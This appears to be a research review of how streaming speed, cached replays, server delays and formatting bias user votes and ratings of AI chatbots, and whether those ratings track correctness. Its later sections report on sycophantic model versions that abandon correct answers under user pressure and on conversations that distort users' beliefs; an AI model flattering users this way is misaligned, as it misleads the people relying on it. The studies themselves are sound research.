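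### A cache that replayed old answers

In March 2026, compar:IA began storing recent answers in a cache to save the cost of generating them again. When a visitor started a conversation, the software drew a random number for each of the two models to decide whether to request a fresh answer or first search the cache for answers the same model had recently given to the same prompt. If it found any, it displayed one at random; otherwise, the model generated a fresh answer. The cache held up to five fresh answers for each combination of model and prompt, and deleted them once 48 hours had passed without anyone sending that prompt to that model.

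When the cache held a suitable answer, visitors were randomly assigned to see either a cached answer or a new one. About 42% of these visitors got a cached answer until 5 April, and 74% after that.

The software was meant to make stored answers look like fresh ones by displaying them in about fifteen pieces, with pauses of a fifth of a second, to imitate streaming. Because of a fault, it cut a pause short whenever the other model produced some text. Half of the stored answers finished within 0.3 seconds of starting. Fresh answers to the same set of prompts took a median of 4.3 seconds, and a quarter took more than 20. Both answers still began at the same moment, but the stored one then appeared almost instantly, usually while the other was still streaming. Chen and colleagues call the instant version a replay.

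From public logs, they identified 11,699 answers that the cache could have supplied between 16 March and 18 May, in conversations that led to 1,005 votes with a clear winner. A replay was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win than a fresh answer to the same prompt, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. In conversations where the cache could have supplied both answers, the left-hand one won 50% of the time when both were fresh and 49% when both were replays. When only one was a replay, it won 26% of the time.

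The stored answers were almost exactly as long as the fresh ones, but they might have been worse in some other way. To check, the researchers compared votes on the same text when an earlier visitor watched the model write it and when the site replayed it later. Among the 265 texts that received clear votes in both forms, a text won on average 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it was replayed. Chance did not always decide which visitor saw which version, so this comparison is less strictly random, but it rules out any difference in wording.

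Voters labeled the same text less favorably when it appeared as a replay. Relative to the answer beside it, the replayed text was 23 points less likely to be labeled "complete", 12 points more likely to be labeled "superficial" and 7 points more likely to be labeled "incorrect". The labels are optional and visitors choose them along with the vote, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Even so, these voters did not treat speed as a sign of reliability, although Termignon and colleagues expected visitors to do so.

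Replays also did worse in thumbs ratings, with 62% fewer thumbs-up and 86% more thumbs-down than fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt. Part of this gap came from the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still streaming. In conversations without replays, 5.6% of answers got a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 points lower for a replay next to a fresh answer, and still 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay, when nothing on the screen was streaming.

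Stored answers can go out of date, for instance when someone asks for today's date, but this doesn't explain the penalty, which was still 24.7 points without such prompts. A change in voting rates doesn't explain it either, because replays did not affect how many visitors voted.

A penalty of this size could distort a ranking. If two models wrote equally well but the site always replayed one model's answers, that model would win about 24% of their contests, and its Bradley–Terry score would be 1.1 lower. The effect on compar:IA's ranking was presumably much smaller, because only about 12% of conversations in this period included an answer that the cache could have supplied.

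Other aspects of presentation also correlate with winning on the site. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. Answers with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary than their rivals won more often, even after the researchers adjusted for length, other formatting and the model. An advantage of one standard deviation in bold text turns an even contest into roughly 53 to 47, and the same advantage in vocabulary turns it into 54 to 46. Voters may be responding to these features themselves, or better answers may tend to have more of them. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that varies presentation and holds content fixed. The cache came close to such an experiment, though it varied delivery instead of formatting, and its effect was several times larger.

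### Why people might prefer text that unfolds

Chen and colleagues call text that appears bit by bit "progressive display" and offer two explanations for its success. First, a streaming answer looks like work in progress, and people may give credit for effort they can see, as they did on the travel sites that produced the labour illusion. Second, text that arrives at a manageable pace is easier to follow and holds the reader's attention, whereas people may skim a block that appears all at once or take it for a stock reply.

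Both explanations predict that replays will lose. They also predict that extra time won't help an answer that is already streaming, because the reader sees the same text appear either way.

Laboratory experiments have found similar but much smaller effects. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine writing fiction or business documents with an AI tool. Each person read ten passages prepared with GPT-4, and clicked a button to see a continuation appear at 160, 600 or 6,000 words a minute, or at 600 words a minute but backwards or in random order. The researchers matched texts with display styles at random, so the quality of the writing should not have favored any style.

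The display affected how good people thought the text was, which the researchers had not predicted. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average quality rating was 0.96 at 600 words a minute, 0.89 at 160 and 0.82 at 6,000. The backwards and random versions scored 0.67 and 0.61. Display style accounted for only about 2% of the variation in perceived quality, compared with 19% of the variation in how comfortable the text was to read.

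The pace with the best quality score was somewhat faster than most people read. It was also the most comfortable, as the readability explanation predicts. Some participants' comments fit the effort explanation better. One said slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power". Another thought the faster versions often lacked depth, and compar:IA's voters similarly called replays superficial.

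The fastest text in this experiment appeared at 1,000 characters in less than two seconds, much like a replay. Yet its quality score was only 0.14 below the best one, while the vote share of identical text on compar:IA fell by half. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because a vote can turn a slight preference into a win. When two answers are otherwise alike, a small difference in how they come across may decide many votes. Laboratory participants also never saw fast and slow text side by side.

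The ideal speed is unclear. The best-rated speed here was about 13 tokens a second, but in QoNext people gave their lowest ratings at 10 tokens a second and their highest at 100.

Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Jin and Gong, which found that people accepted AI answers more readily and felt more immersed when the text appeared word by word instead of line by line. The advantage was smaller when they needed to understand the content. This fits poorly with the readability explanation, because text that is easier to follow should help most when understanding matters.

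### Answers slowed by busy servers

Chen and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of speed with the cache, so they also used a natural experiment in which answers streamed normally but took longer than usual because servers were busy.

Until October 2026, a second fault in compar:IA's software passed these delays on to other visitors, because the server held up all other requests while it waited for a slow model. The researchers compared the time each answer took with the time the same model normally took to write that much text. They then used the model's delays for other visitors that day to isolate the part of the delay due to load.

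Their results are per log unit of slowness, which corresponds to an answer taking about 2.7 times as long as usual. Multiplying by 0.69 gives the effect of a doubling in response time, which the table below shows in percentage points. The third column uses all the variation in slowness, so its estimates are precise but open to confounding. The last column uses only the variation due to load and includes 95% confidence intervals.

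| Outcome | Usual rate | Any slowness | Slowness due to load |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slower answer wins the vote | 50% | +0.1 | −2.0 (−5.4 to +1.4) |
| The answer gets a thumbs-up | 6.0% | 0.0 | +0.3 (−0.2 to +0.8) |
| The answer gets a thumbs-down | 2.8% | +0.1 | +0.4 (+0.1 to +0.7) |
| The visitor asks a second question (both answers slower) | 23.1% | −1.3 | −1.4 (−2.7 to 0.0) |

Slowness had little effect on votes. For comparison, an answer twice as long as another has an advantage of about 9.6 points on the site.

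The interval based on server load rules out a large reward for slowness, but the penalty could still be as much as 5.4 points per doubling of the wait, which would be a substantial speed bias. The estimate that uses all slow answers is far more precise and very close to zero, though a confounder could be hiding an effect. The method also affects the result. When the researchers ignored which of the two models was on the left, they found a penalty of about 4.6 points per doubling, just large enough to be statistically significant. The version in the table is more trustworthy because it compares the same two models in the same positions.

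These delays also slowed the whole answer, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a longer wait before the first word, which Tan and colleagues tested.

People usually describe speed bias as marking an answer down for being slow, and thumbs ratings on single answers measure this most closely. Chen and colleagues compared answers whose neighbouring answers had been equally slow. A doubling of slowness was associated with about two fewer thumbs-up and two more thumbs-down per thousand answers (0.18 percentage points each, or 0.26 per log unit).

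Slow answers probably miss some thumbs-up more because visitors have less opportunity to give them than because the wait annoys visitors. While waiting for the slower answer, a visitor can already react to the one that has finished, and answers next to a slow one did get more thumbs-up. The loss of thumbs-up nearly disappears in the table, which does not adjust for the neighbouring answer.

The evidence for a rise in thumbs-down is stronger. The rise appears with and without the adjustment, and the load-based estimate of 0.4 points is about 15% of the usual rate. Visitors gave more reactions of every kind when servers were busy, which may explain part of the rise. But among answers that got any reaction, the share of thumbs-up also fell, by about 1.1 points for a doubling. These ratings do seem to have a small speed bias.

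### The cost that votes miss

Waiting had a clearer effect on whether visitors asked a second question. When both answers took twice as long as usual, the chance that they did fell by about 1.3 percentage points from a base of 23.1%. Comparing faster and slower conversations by the same person gave similar results.

Nearly all the loss came from the longest delays. Chen and colleagues divided conversations into tenths by how slow they were for their length and model. In the fastest eight tenths, where median waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, the continuation rate varied by less than half a point. In the slowest tenth, with a median wait of 111 seconds, the rate was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest.

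Blind votes can't measure this loss when both answers are slow. Suppose two equally good answers normally take 20 seconds each, and on a busy day both take 40. Each still wins half the votes, so a ranking based on votes would look the same on both days. But on the busy day, for every 1,000 visitors, about 13 who would have asked a second question don't.

The third study looked for the same effect in ordinary use of ChatGPT. The WildChat website offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to collect the conversations. Its users talked to one model at a time and gave no ratings, so continuation was the only measure available. The researchers analysed 4,378,514 replies from April 2023 to July 2025, with a median response time of 6 seconds. To isolate the effect of load, they compared models in use during the same hour, some of which were running slower than usual.

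Users sent another message after 39.2% of replies. Waiting 12 seconds instead of 6 lowered that rate by about 0.8 percentage points, or 1.1 points when the analysis counted only delays caused by load.

These results are less clear-cut than those from compar:IA. The load-based effect was clear for the older GPT-3.5 models but not detectable for GPT-4 and its successors, or for the first reply in a conversation. Unlike in compar:IA, most of the fall came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest, and very long waits added little. It is also hard to tell how much the lost messages mattered, since neither dataset records whether people had already got what they needed.

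Slowness also seems to discourage programmers. Copilot Arena, a free code editor extension, suggests two ways to continue the user's code, one above the other, and counts accepting a suggestion as a vote. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Copilot Arena* that the longer users waited for the slower suggestion, the less often they accepted either. This is a raw correlation, and models may have been slower where the code was difficult. Still, the team began to favour faster pairs of models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07.

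Copilot Arena waits until both suggestions are ready before displaying either. In the project's first results, in 2024, Arena found that people "don't necessarily prefer faster models". This is weak evidence against speed bias, because users could not see which model was faster. It mainly suggests that the faster models in the comparison did not write better code.

In the same results, the order in which suggestions appeared had a much stronger effect. Of the suggestions that users accepted, 82% were the top one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 87% of the time when it was on top and 23% when it was on the bottom. Habit may play a part, since accepting the top suggestion takes one key and accepting the bottom one takes two. But users took a median of 7 seconds to decide, so they were probably reading. Copilot Arena randomizes the order so that this doesn't favour any model. On compar:IA, where the answers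 are side by side, Zilinskas and colleagues found no position bias, with the left-hand answer winning 49.9% of votes.

### Limits of the field evidence

The cache could only replay answers to prompts that people had repeated, which are not typical prompts. The most common one accounted for 19% of the answers in the study, and the top ten for 62%. Many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. Two models will often answer such a question in nearly the same way, so visitors have little except delivery to judge. But the penalty was 19 points for short answers and 48 for long ones, so it doesn't seem to be limited to one-line replies, though there was no statistically clear trend with length.

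Schools use compar:IA widely, and teachers may have assigned many of the repeated prompts. A replay typically came within an hour of the text's first appearance. Some visitors may therefore have recognised an answer from a classmate's screen and rated it lower because it seemed like a stock reply, largely regardless of how quickly it appeared.

The public data also show which answers were replays, but not which fresh answers the cache could have replaced. Chen and colleagues had to reconstruct this from logs that omit some conversations, and they could not match 6% of replays to an earlier answer. Stricter inclusion rules gave penalties of 24 and 25 points, so these gaps are unlikely to have affected the result much.

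The bigger gap is that the data don't show whether readers prefer steady text because it suggests the model is working or because it is easier to read. The researchers propose an experiment in which everyone receives the same answer over the same length of time, but the text appears steadily for some readers and mostly in a burst at the end for others. They would tell half of the readers that software sets the pace, regardless of how much work the model did. If those readers had a weaker preference for steady text, apparent effort would be the likelier explanation. Otherwise, readability would be.

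compar:IA may already be collecting relevant evidence. In October 2026 its developers fixed the fault that cut the pauses short, so a longer stored answer should now take about three seconds to unfold, as they originally intended. If the site still replays answers, votes since the fix could show whether three seconds of imitation streaming is enough to remove the penalty.

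## Why studies of waiting reach different results

Waiting raises ratings in some studies and lowers them in others. *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022) found both effects in a single experiment. The studies also differ in what they delayed, how long they delayed it, and what they asked people to judge.

| Study | What varied | Range | Text or speech | Judgment | Effect of slower delivery |
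|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | First word | 2–20 s | Text | Ratings once, after three tasks | Higher |
| Guo and colleagues, pauses | Pause before or during the text | 3–7 s | Text | Rating of each answer | Lower |
| Guo and colleagues, pace | Writing pace | About 1–9 s per English answer | Text | Rating of each answer | Lower |
| Zhou and colleagues | Writing pace | 2–63 s per 1,000 characters | Text | Rating of each passage | Highest in the middle |
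| Maslych and colleagues | First word | 1.5–6.5 s | Speech | Rating of each character | Lower |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | Whole reply | 0.2–0.4 s or about 2.3 s | Text | Ratings once, after one conversation | Higher for new users, lower for experienced ones |
| Tabacof | Whole answer | 5–20 s extra | Text | Optional click | Slightly higher |
| Chen and colleagues, cache | Whole answer, instant or streamed | Medians of 0.3 and 4.3 s | Text | Vote | Higher when streamed |
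| Chen and colleagues, busy servers | Whole answer | Median of 20 s | Text | Vote | No clear effect |
| Chen and colleagues, WildChat | Whole answer | Median of 6 s | Text | None, only continuation | Fewer further messages |

### Different parts of the wait

Tan and colleagues found that a later first word raised ratings, while Chen and colleagues found that slower answers won no more votes. These results conflict less than they seem to, because compar:IA starts both answers together. A long wait for the first word therefore can't help either answer win, and the votes wouldn't show the effect that Tan and colleagues found even if every visitor felt it.

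The votes show that longer total time is unlikely to have raised the ratings. At the pace Tan and colleagues used, a 500-token answer that starts after 9 seconds instead of 2 finishes after 29 seconds instead of 22, about 40% of a doubling. Chen and colleagues largely ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points for a full doubling, so this increase would add at most about 0.6 points. If waiting makes an answer seem better, it probably does so before the text begins, when users have nothing to read and may wonder what the model is doing.

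But studies that delayed similar parts of the wait also reached different results. Ratings were higher after 9 seconds than after 2 in one experiment, but lower after 7 seconds than after 3 in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Most of the pauses in Guo and colleagues' experiment interrupted text that had already started, which may look more like a fault than like thinking, but the position of the pause made little difference to the ratings. The two studies of writing pace had similarly conflicting results.

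Some earlier research reviewed by Gnewuch and colleagues suggests that ratings may rise with a short delay and fall with a long one. This pattern can explain why ratings rose in one study and fell in another over much the same range of delays only if the best delay differs between settings. It might, if people's expectations differ too.

### What people expect

People's expectations plausibly explain the results on speech. According to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on AI voice agents, the gap between turns in human conversation is often only about a fifth of a second. The fastest characters in the virtual-reality study took 1.5 seconds to reply, about seven times as long, and the slowest took more than thirty times as long. In writing, people are used to waiting while someone types. The fact that people penalize a delay in speech is therefore weak evidence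 that they will penalize the same delay in text.

Gnewuch and colleagues tested whether experience with chatbots changes how people react to a delay. They recruited 202 people from a university's student pool to ask a chatbot for a better mobile phone plan. The chatbot replied either almost instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds, with the same dialogue design in both cases. Participants then rated the chatbot's "social presence", a sense of warm, human contact, on a scale from 1 to 7.

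People who had never used a chatbot averaged 3.12 with instant replies and 3.80 with delayed ones. Those who had used one averaged 4.25 with instant replies and 3.74 with delayed ones. The overall averages were 3.71 and 3.76, so a study that ignored experience would have found almost no effect of delay.

Gnewuch and colleagues argue that newcomers expected the chatbot to behave like a person, who needs time to type, whereas experienced users expected a machine to reply at once. They did not measure these expectations, because asking about speed beforehand would have drawn attention to it. They also could not randomly assign people's prior experience with chatbots, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Only 67 participants got instant replies, about half of them newcomers. The delay had no direct effect on whether people intended to use the chatbot, only a small indirect one through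 social presence, which is not the same as answer quality.

Experience with chatbots also meant something different in 2020, when the researchers submitted their paper, because most chatbots then gave short replies at once. Everyone in the experiment by Tan and colleagues used AI assistants at least monthly, yet they rated answers higher after 9 seconds than after 2. Regular users of today's assistants may have learned that a good answer can take a while. One participant who waited 20 seconds assumed the AI was slow because it was "providing quite a bit of information".

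A question's difficulty may matter for the same reason. Chen and colleagues cite research from 2014 in which people judged others' decisions more favourably when the amount of thought suited the difficulty. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, cite evidence that web search users, who expect instant results, prefer the faster of two pages with identical content. In their own experiment, delay had similar effects on writing and advice tasks, but neither group of tasks included simple factual questions for comparison.

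Later work suggests that expectations can also make a fast reply unwelcome. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas on customer-service chats in which AI assisted human agents. Customers who had just been misunderstood by a chatbot took unusually fast replies as a sign that they were still talking to it, and their mood worsened.

Expectations can explain almost any result after the fact, because researchers can assume that people expected a delay whenever ratings rise and didn't whenever they fall. Testing the explanation therefore requires a study that measures or changes expectations, except perhaps for speech, where the normal gap is well known.

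### Judging one answer or comparing several

People may also notice slowness more when they have something faster to compare it with. Participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues experienced only one delay, while those in the two studies that found the clearest penalties experienced a range of speeds. Guo and colleagues had participants rate 54 answers per session, with varying pauses and paces, and score the responsiveness of each one. Maslych and colleagues gave each person all three delays and asked after each conversation whether the character had been quick to respond.

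Repeated questions about speed probably made participants pay more attention to it. This could explain much of the disagreement over short waits for text, but none of these studies randomly varied how many delays a person experienced. Comparing two answers doesn't always hurt the slower one. On compar:IA, visitors could see which of two streaming answers finished later, and the later one won about as often as the earlier one.

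Voting can also magnify a small difference, such as the 0.14 points that separated the best-rated pace from the fastest in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Suppose voters see two answers with an average difference of that size, and their individual judgments of the difference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The better-liked answer's share of the vote is then

P(win) = Φ(0.14/s)

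where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the answers differ in many ways and s is 1, it wins 56% of the time. If they are nearly identical and voters mostly agree, so that s is only 0.2, it wins 76%. These values of s are invented, but they show how the same small difference in ratings could produce either a narrow lead or a rout.

The compar:IA data fit this idea. About 36% of votes in Chen and colleagues' baseline comparisons were ties, and replaying one of the two answers made a tie about 10 percentage points less likely. The penalty for a replay was 15.9 points when they counted a tie as half a win and 25.8 points among votes with a clear winner. Replayed answers also got lower thumbs ratings, so the choice between votes and single ratings seems to affect the size of the penalty more than its direction.

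### Who stays to rate

A wait can also change ratings by driving some users away. Suppose 100 users rate a chatbot. Sixty are patient, and 70% of them approve. The other 40 are impatient, and 40% of them approve. The overall approval rate is therefore (42 + 16) / 100, or 58%.

Now suppose the chatbot slows down and 30 of the impatient users leave without rating it. The remaining 10 give 4 approvals and the patient users still give 42. The approval rate is now 46 out of 70, or 66%, which is 8 points higher even though nobody is happier and there are 12 fewer approvals. The rate rises because the users who left were less positive than average.

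This could not easily explain the increase in confirmed resolutions in the experiment on Intercom's support agent, Fin. Intercom calculates Fin's resolution rate by dividing resolutions by the number of conversations in which Fin was involved, whether or not the user gave feedback. Intercom explains that an earlier version of that total also included conversations in which Fin never had the chance to answer. If the experiment used either total, people who left silently still counted. In the invented example, the equivalent rate would fall from 58% to 46%.

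Users leaving can explain the larger increase in assumed resolutions, as Intercom expected. It might also raise confirmed resolutions, which depend on the last answer. Someone who clicks "that helped" and then asks another question may get a bad answer and no longer count as confirmed. If a long wait discourages the second question, the conversation still counts. Tabacof does not report how many users asked further questions, so it is unclear whether this happened often enough to produce a rise of 0.4 points.

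Another possible explanation is that people were more willing to click after long delays, since more of them answered the satisfaction survey. But if they had become more willing to give any kind of feedback, negative feedback should also have risen, and it did not.

On compar:IA, replays had almost no effect on how many visitors voted. Chen and colleagues calculated how much a change in who voted could have distorted the result, assuming that replays affected everyone's likelihood of voting in the same direction. Even with the largest such distortion, the penalty was at least 29 points in the conversations they checked. Delays from busy servers didn't detectably change the voting rate either. However, the public data include only completed answers, so they could miss visitors who gave up partway through.

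### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would use the same prepared texts for everyone and vary the wait for the first word separately from the streaming speed. For example, a 300-token answer could start after 2 or 9 seconds and then stream at 25 or 60 tokens a second. An answer that started early and streamed slowly would finish after 14 seconds, as would one that started late and streamed quickly. The other two combinations would take 7 and 21 seconds. If only total time matters, the two 14-second versions should get equal ratings. If people take an initial pause as a sign of thought, the one that starts late should get higher ratings.

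Researchers could test the effect of expectations by first letting participants practise with either a fast or a slow assistant. Some participants could then rate a single answer, while others compare answers delivered at different speeds. Participants should be free to leave without losing their pay, and the analysis should include everyone who started.

Half of the texts should contain a specific error, such as a date off by one day. Chen and colleagues suggest asking readers how likely a particular claim is to be correct before asking for an overall judgment. This would show whether delivery changes what people believe or only how much they like the answer.

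Guo and colleagues came closest to this design and have published their data, so an easy first step would be to check whether pauses before the first word lowered ratings as much as pauses in the middle of an answer.

The full experiment would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in thoughtfulness as big as the one Tan and colleagues found between 2 and 9 seconds, it would need about 160 people per delay, twice as many as they had. If each person rated only one answer, testing whether delay affects wrong answers differently from right ones would take about four times as many people in total, roughly 1,300, even if that difference were as large as the effect of delay itself.

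## Whether user ratings track correctness

In the earlier invented example of a mild speed bias, a faster but wrong answer won a majority only when fewer than about 11% of voters noticed the error. The best recent experiment suggests that the share of real voters who notice may be even lower than that for some errors.

### Ratings before and after people learn the truth

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question to 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Each participant saw either a correct or a wrong answer, assigned at random. The wrong answers were daily watering for the plant, an acceleration of 8 instead of 2 metres per second squared, and a starting dose of labetalol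 five times the correct one. Participants had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating it.

Participants could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated correct answers 3.78 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. They trusted a chatbot that had answered correctly only 0.08 standard deviations more than one that had not. After they learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again, the gap grew to 1.94 standard deviations, which suggests that they cared a great deal about correctness once they knew about it.

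If ratings follow a normal distribution, a gap of d standard deviations can be read as a probability. A randomly chosen person who saw the correct answer gives a higher rating than one who saw the wrong answer with probability

P = Φ(d/√2)

For trust, the figure is 52% before the truth was revealed and 91% afterwards. For perceived accuracy, where the gap was 0.16 standard deviations, it is 55%.

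The trust ratings also allow a crude estimate of how many people noticed the errors. If those who noticed reacted as strongly as people did after the reveal, and everyone else trusted right and wrong answers equally, the share who noticed would be 0.08/1.94, or about 4%, well below 11%. The true share may be higher, because someone who suspects an error will react less than someone who knows about it.

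Most participants also saw a sign of how confident the chatbot was, such as a "high confidence" label. The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right. Answers with a high-confidence sign scored 3.77 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence sign 3.62, so the sign affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Among these participants, the gap between right and wrong answers did not differ significantly between topics, even though the physics answer showed its faulty formula, which participants could have checked.

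The participants had not asked these questions and had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so they may have read less carefully than a patient about to take the drug. The experiment also used only three wrong answers. In QoNext, accuracy affected ratings more than anything else, but the errors it tested were deliberately easy to notice.

Smaller studies suggest that people miss errors in more realistic tasks too. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes an AI tool that comments on students' solutions to physics problems. Students rated the correctness of its comments 4.3 out of 5 when the comments were right and 4.0 when they were wrong. This comparison included only nine wrong cases, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) examines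 advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts judged perfect and imperfect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants argued for either a true or a false answer, and the researchers found no evidence that they were more persuasive overall when the answer was true.

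Seeing a second answer may help people notice errors. If one model says 14 April and the other says 15 April, the reader knows that at least one is wrong. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to score single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between pairs of the same answers. The scores and choices disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers concluded from examples that people tended to give dense answers higher scores when rating them singly but to prefer accurate ones in a direct comparison. Many of the disagreements involved answers of similar quality, and the model that wrote the answers was far weaker than today's. Still, the study gives some reason to expect blind votes to track correctness better than thumbs ratings do.

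### Why users often cannot check

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they need another source to judge the reply. Finding one takes up the time that the chatbot was supposed to save.

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users about whether they check AI answers. About 95% said they checked some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The most common method was to look for more information online. About 39% said they checked when the subject was important or the stakes were high. On average, people neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when an answer seems obviously false. Users who do this will miss errors that look plausible.

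In an interview for the same project, one person said they skipped the sources when in a rush. If this is common, the users who most want a fast answer are also the least likely to discover that it is wrong. Speed would then be more dangerous than an average across all users would show, but none of these studies compared hurried users with patient ones.

Trust adds to the problem. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examines how people search for information with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong. Participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was correct, but less likely to when it was wrong. Greater trust did not help them tell correct first answers from wrong ones.

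### What an immediate rating misses

Some users eventually discover an error, but usually after they have rated the answer. Someone who asks in January for the date 90 days ahead may not find out until April that the answer was off by a day, and by then they are unlikely to change a thumbs-up.

Thumbs ratings of Claude fit this account. *Who's in Charge?* looks at conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal decisions, for instance by having Claude write their romantic messages word for word. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average where users had acted on the advice, which they often regretted, but not where they had adopted false beliefs. Presumably users who regretted a message knew that something had gone wrong, while those with false beliefs did not. The data are correlational, and each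 rating applied to a whole conversation, so other explanations are possible.

An immediate rating can also miss benefits. In a Microsoft Research experiment reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 American workers to write two professional briefs with an AI assistant, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work at a client company. For the first brief, a random half used an assistant that made them plan before it wrote a draft. It displayed panels in which they specified their message, reader and goal, and then divided the task into parts. The others had an ordinary chat window beside an editable document. For the second brief, everyone used the ordinary version.

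After the researchers removed the formatting, an AI judge scored the essays from 1 to 4 on each of seven qualities. Essays written with the planning panels scored 0.089 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.155), or about 0.3 standard deviations. Human raters read a sample of 107 essays from both tasks and also preferred those written with the panels, by a wider margin. Yet participants who used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the work more demanding.

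The lower rating may have been reasonable. Participants spent about 28 minutes on the first brief with the panels and 16 without them, and a busy person might not think a slightly better essay was worth the extra time. Participants also could not have known that the panels had improved their work, because nobody wrote the same brief both ways.

Participants rated helpfulness right after the first brief, so their ratings could not reflect the benefits that appeared later. Those who had used the panels gave the AI clearer instructions, and their second briefs, written without the panels, scored 0.070 points higher than the others'. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though only about half of all participants returned for this test.

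The panels changed the text and made people do extra work, so this is not speed bias. The experiment is still relevant to speed because a company that relied on the helpfulness ratings would have removed a slower process that produced better essays. Users may also misjudge how much time an assistant saves. Kewenig and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down.

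### What people reward when they cannot see the truth

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews earlier findings on what else influences ratings. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are. Sharma and colleagues found that people prefer answers that agree with them. Other researchers found that AI models that imitate human judgments favour longer answers.

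In the experiment with confidence signs, even a label next to an answer could make the answer seem more accurate, which adds to the evidence on assertiveness.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model: one with no special instructions, an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two that flattered the user, either mildly or strongly. It first tested them on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60%, and the most flattering one 9%.

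Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a ban on single-use plastics with one of the four versions. They gave the objective version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary one 4.41. They also trusted the objective version less and found it less respectful. They did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users often. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the updated model agreed with users too much.

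Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but measured approval in discussions of opinions, which have no correct answer. Their experiment therefore cannot show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. People may have disliked the objective version's tone. They may also have disliked having their views challenged, since they became less sure of their opinion in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary version.

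The newest evidence on length comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared what people say they want with what they reward. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of several qualities in an AI's answers. The participants then wrote prompts, each sent to as many as four models, and scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 of these scores.

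On average, people rated the importance of factuality at 89 out of 100, almost the same as helpfulness, which came first with 90. But length, which the survey had not mentioned, was the feature most strongly associated with their scores for answers. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after adjustment for the model and the other measured features. By the same measure, greater relevance to the prompt was associated with scores 3.7 points higher, lists and headings with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals and disclaimers with scores 2.1 points lower.

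People's stated priorities predicted their scores when the researchers measured each model's qualities by other participants' impressions of it. For example, people who valued factuality gave relatively high scores to models that others perceived as factual. People who gave a quality high priority did not significantly favour answers with more of the text features chosen to represent it, but those features were rough measures. For factuality, the researchers counted numbers and capitalised words, which is a poor measure of truth.

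People seem to rate answers higher when they perceive them as more factual, and they perceived longer answers as more factual. That perception could be an error or a sound inference. Longer answers often do contain more information, but the study did not check whether the answers were true. But people whose comments asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers in their data.

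### Corrections in users' own words

A user who notices an error may say so in the next message. Such corrections contain more information than a thumbs-down, but researchers disagree about how useful they are.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi analysed user feedback in two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS. They found that one could learn from it when and why users object to an answer. They then tested whether training a model on the content of the feedback, such as a request for clarification, improved its performance more than training it only on whether the feedback was positive or negative. The content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. They concluded that the feedback was a noisy signal for training.

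Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the method of evaluation instead. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account rather than only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without simulated feedback that explained the error. The stronger model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it.

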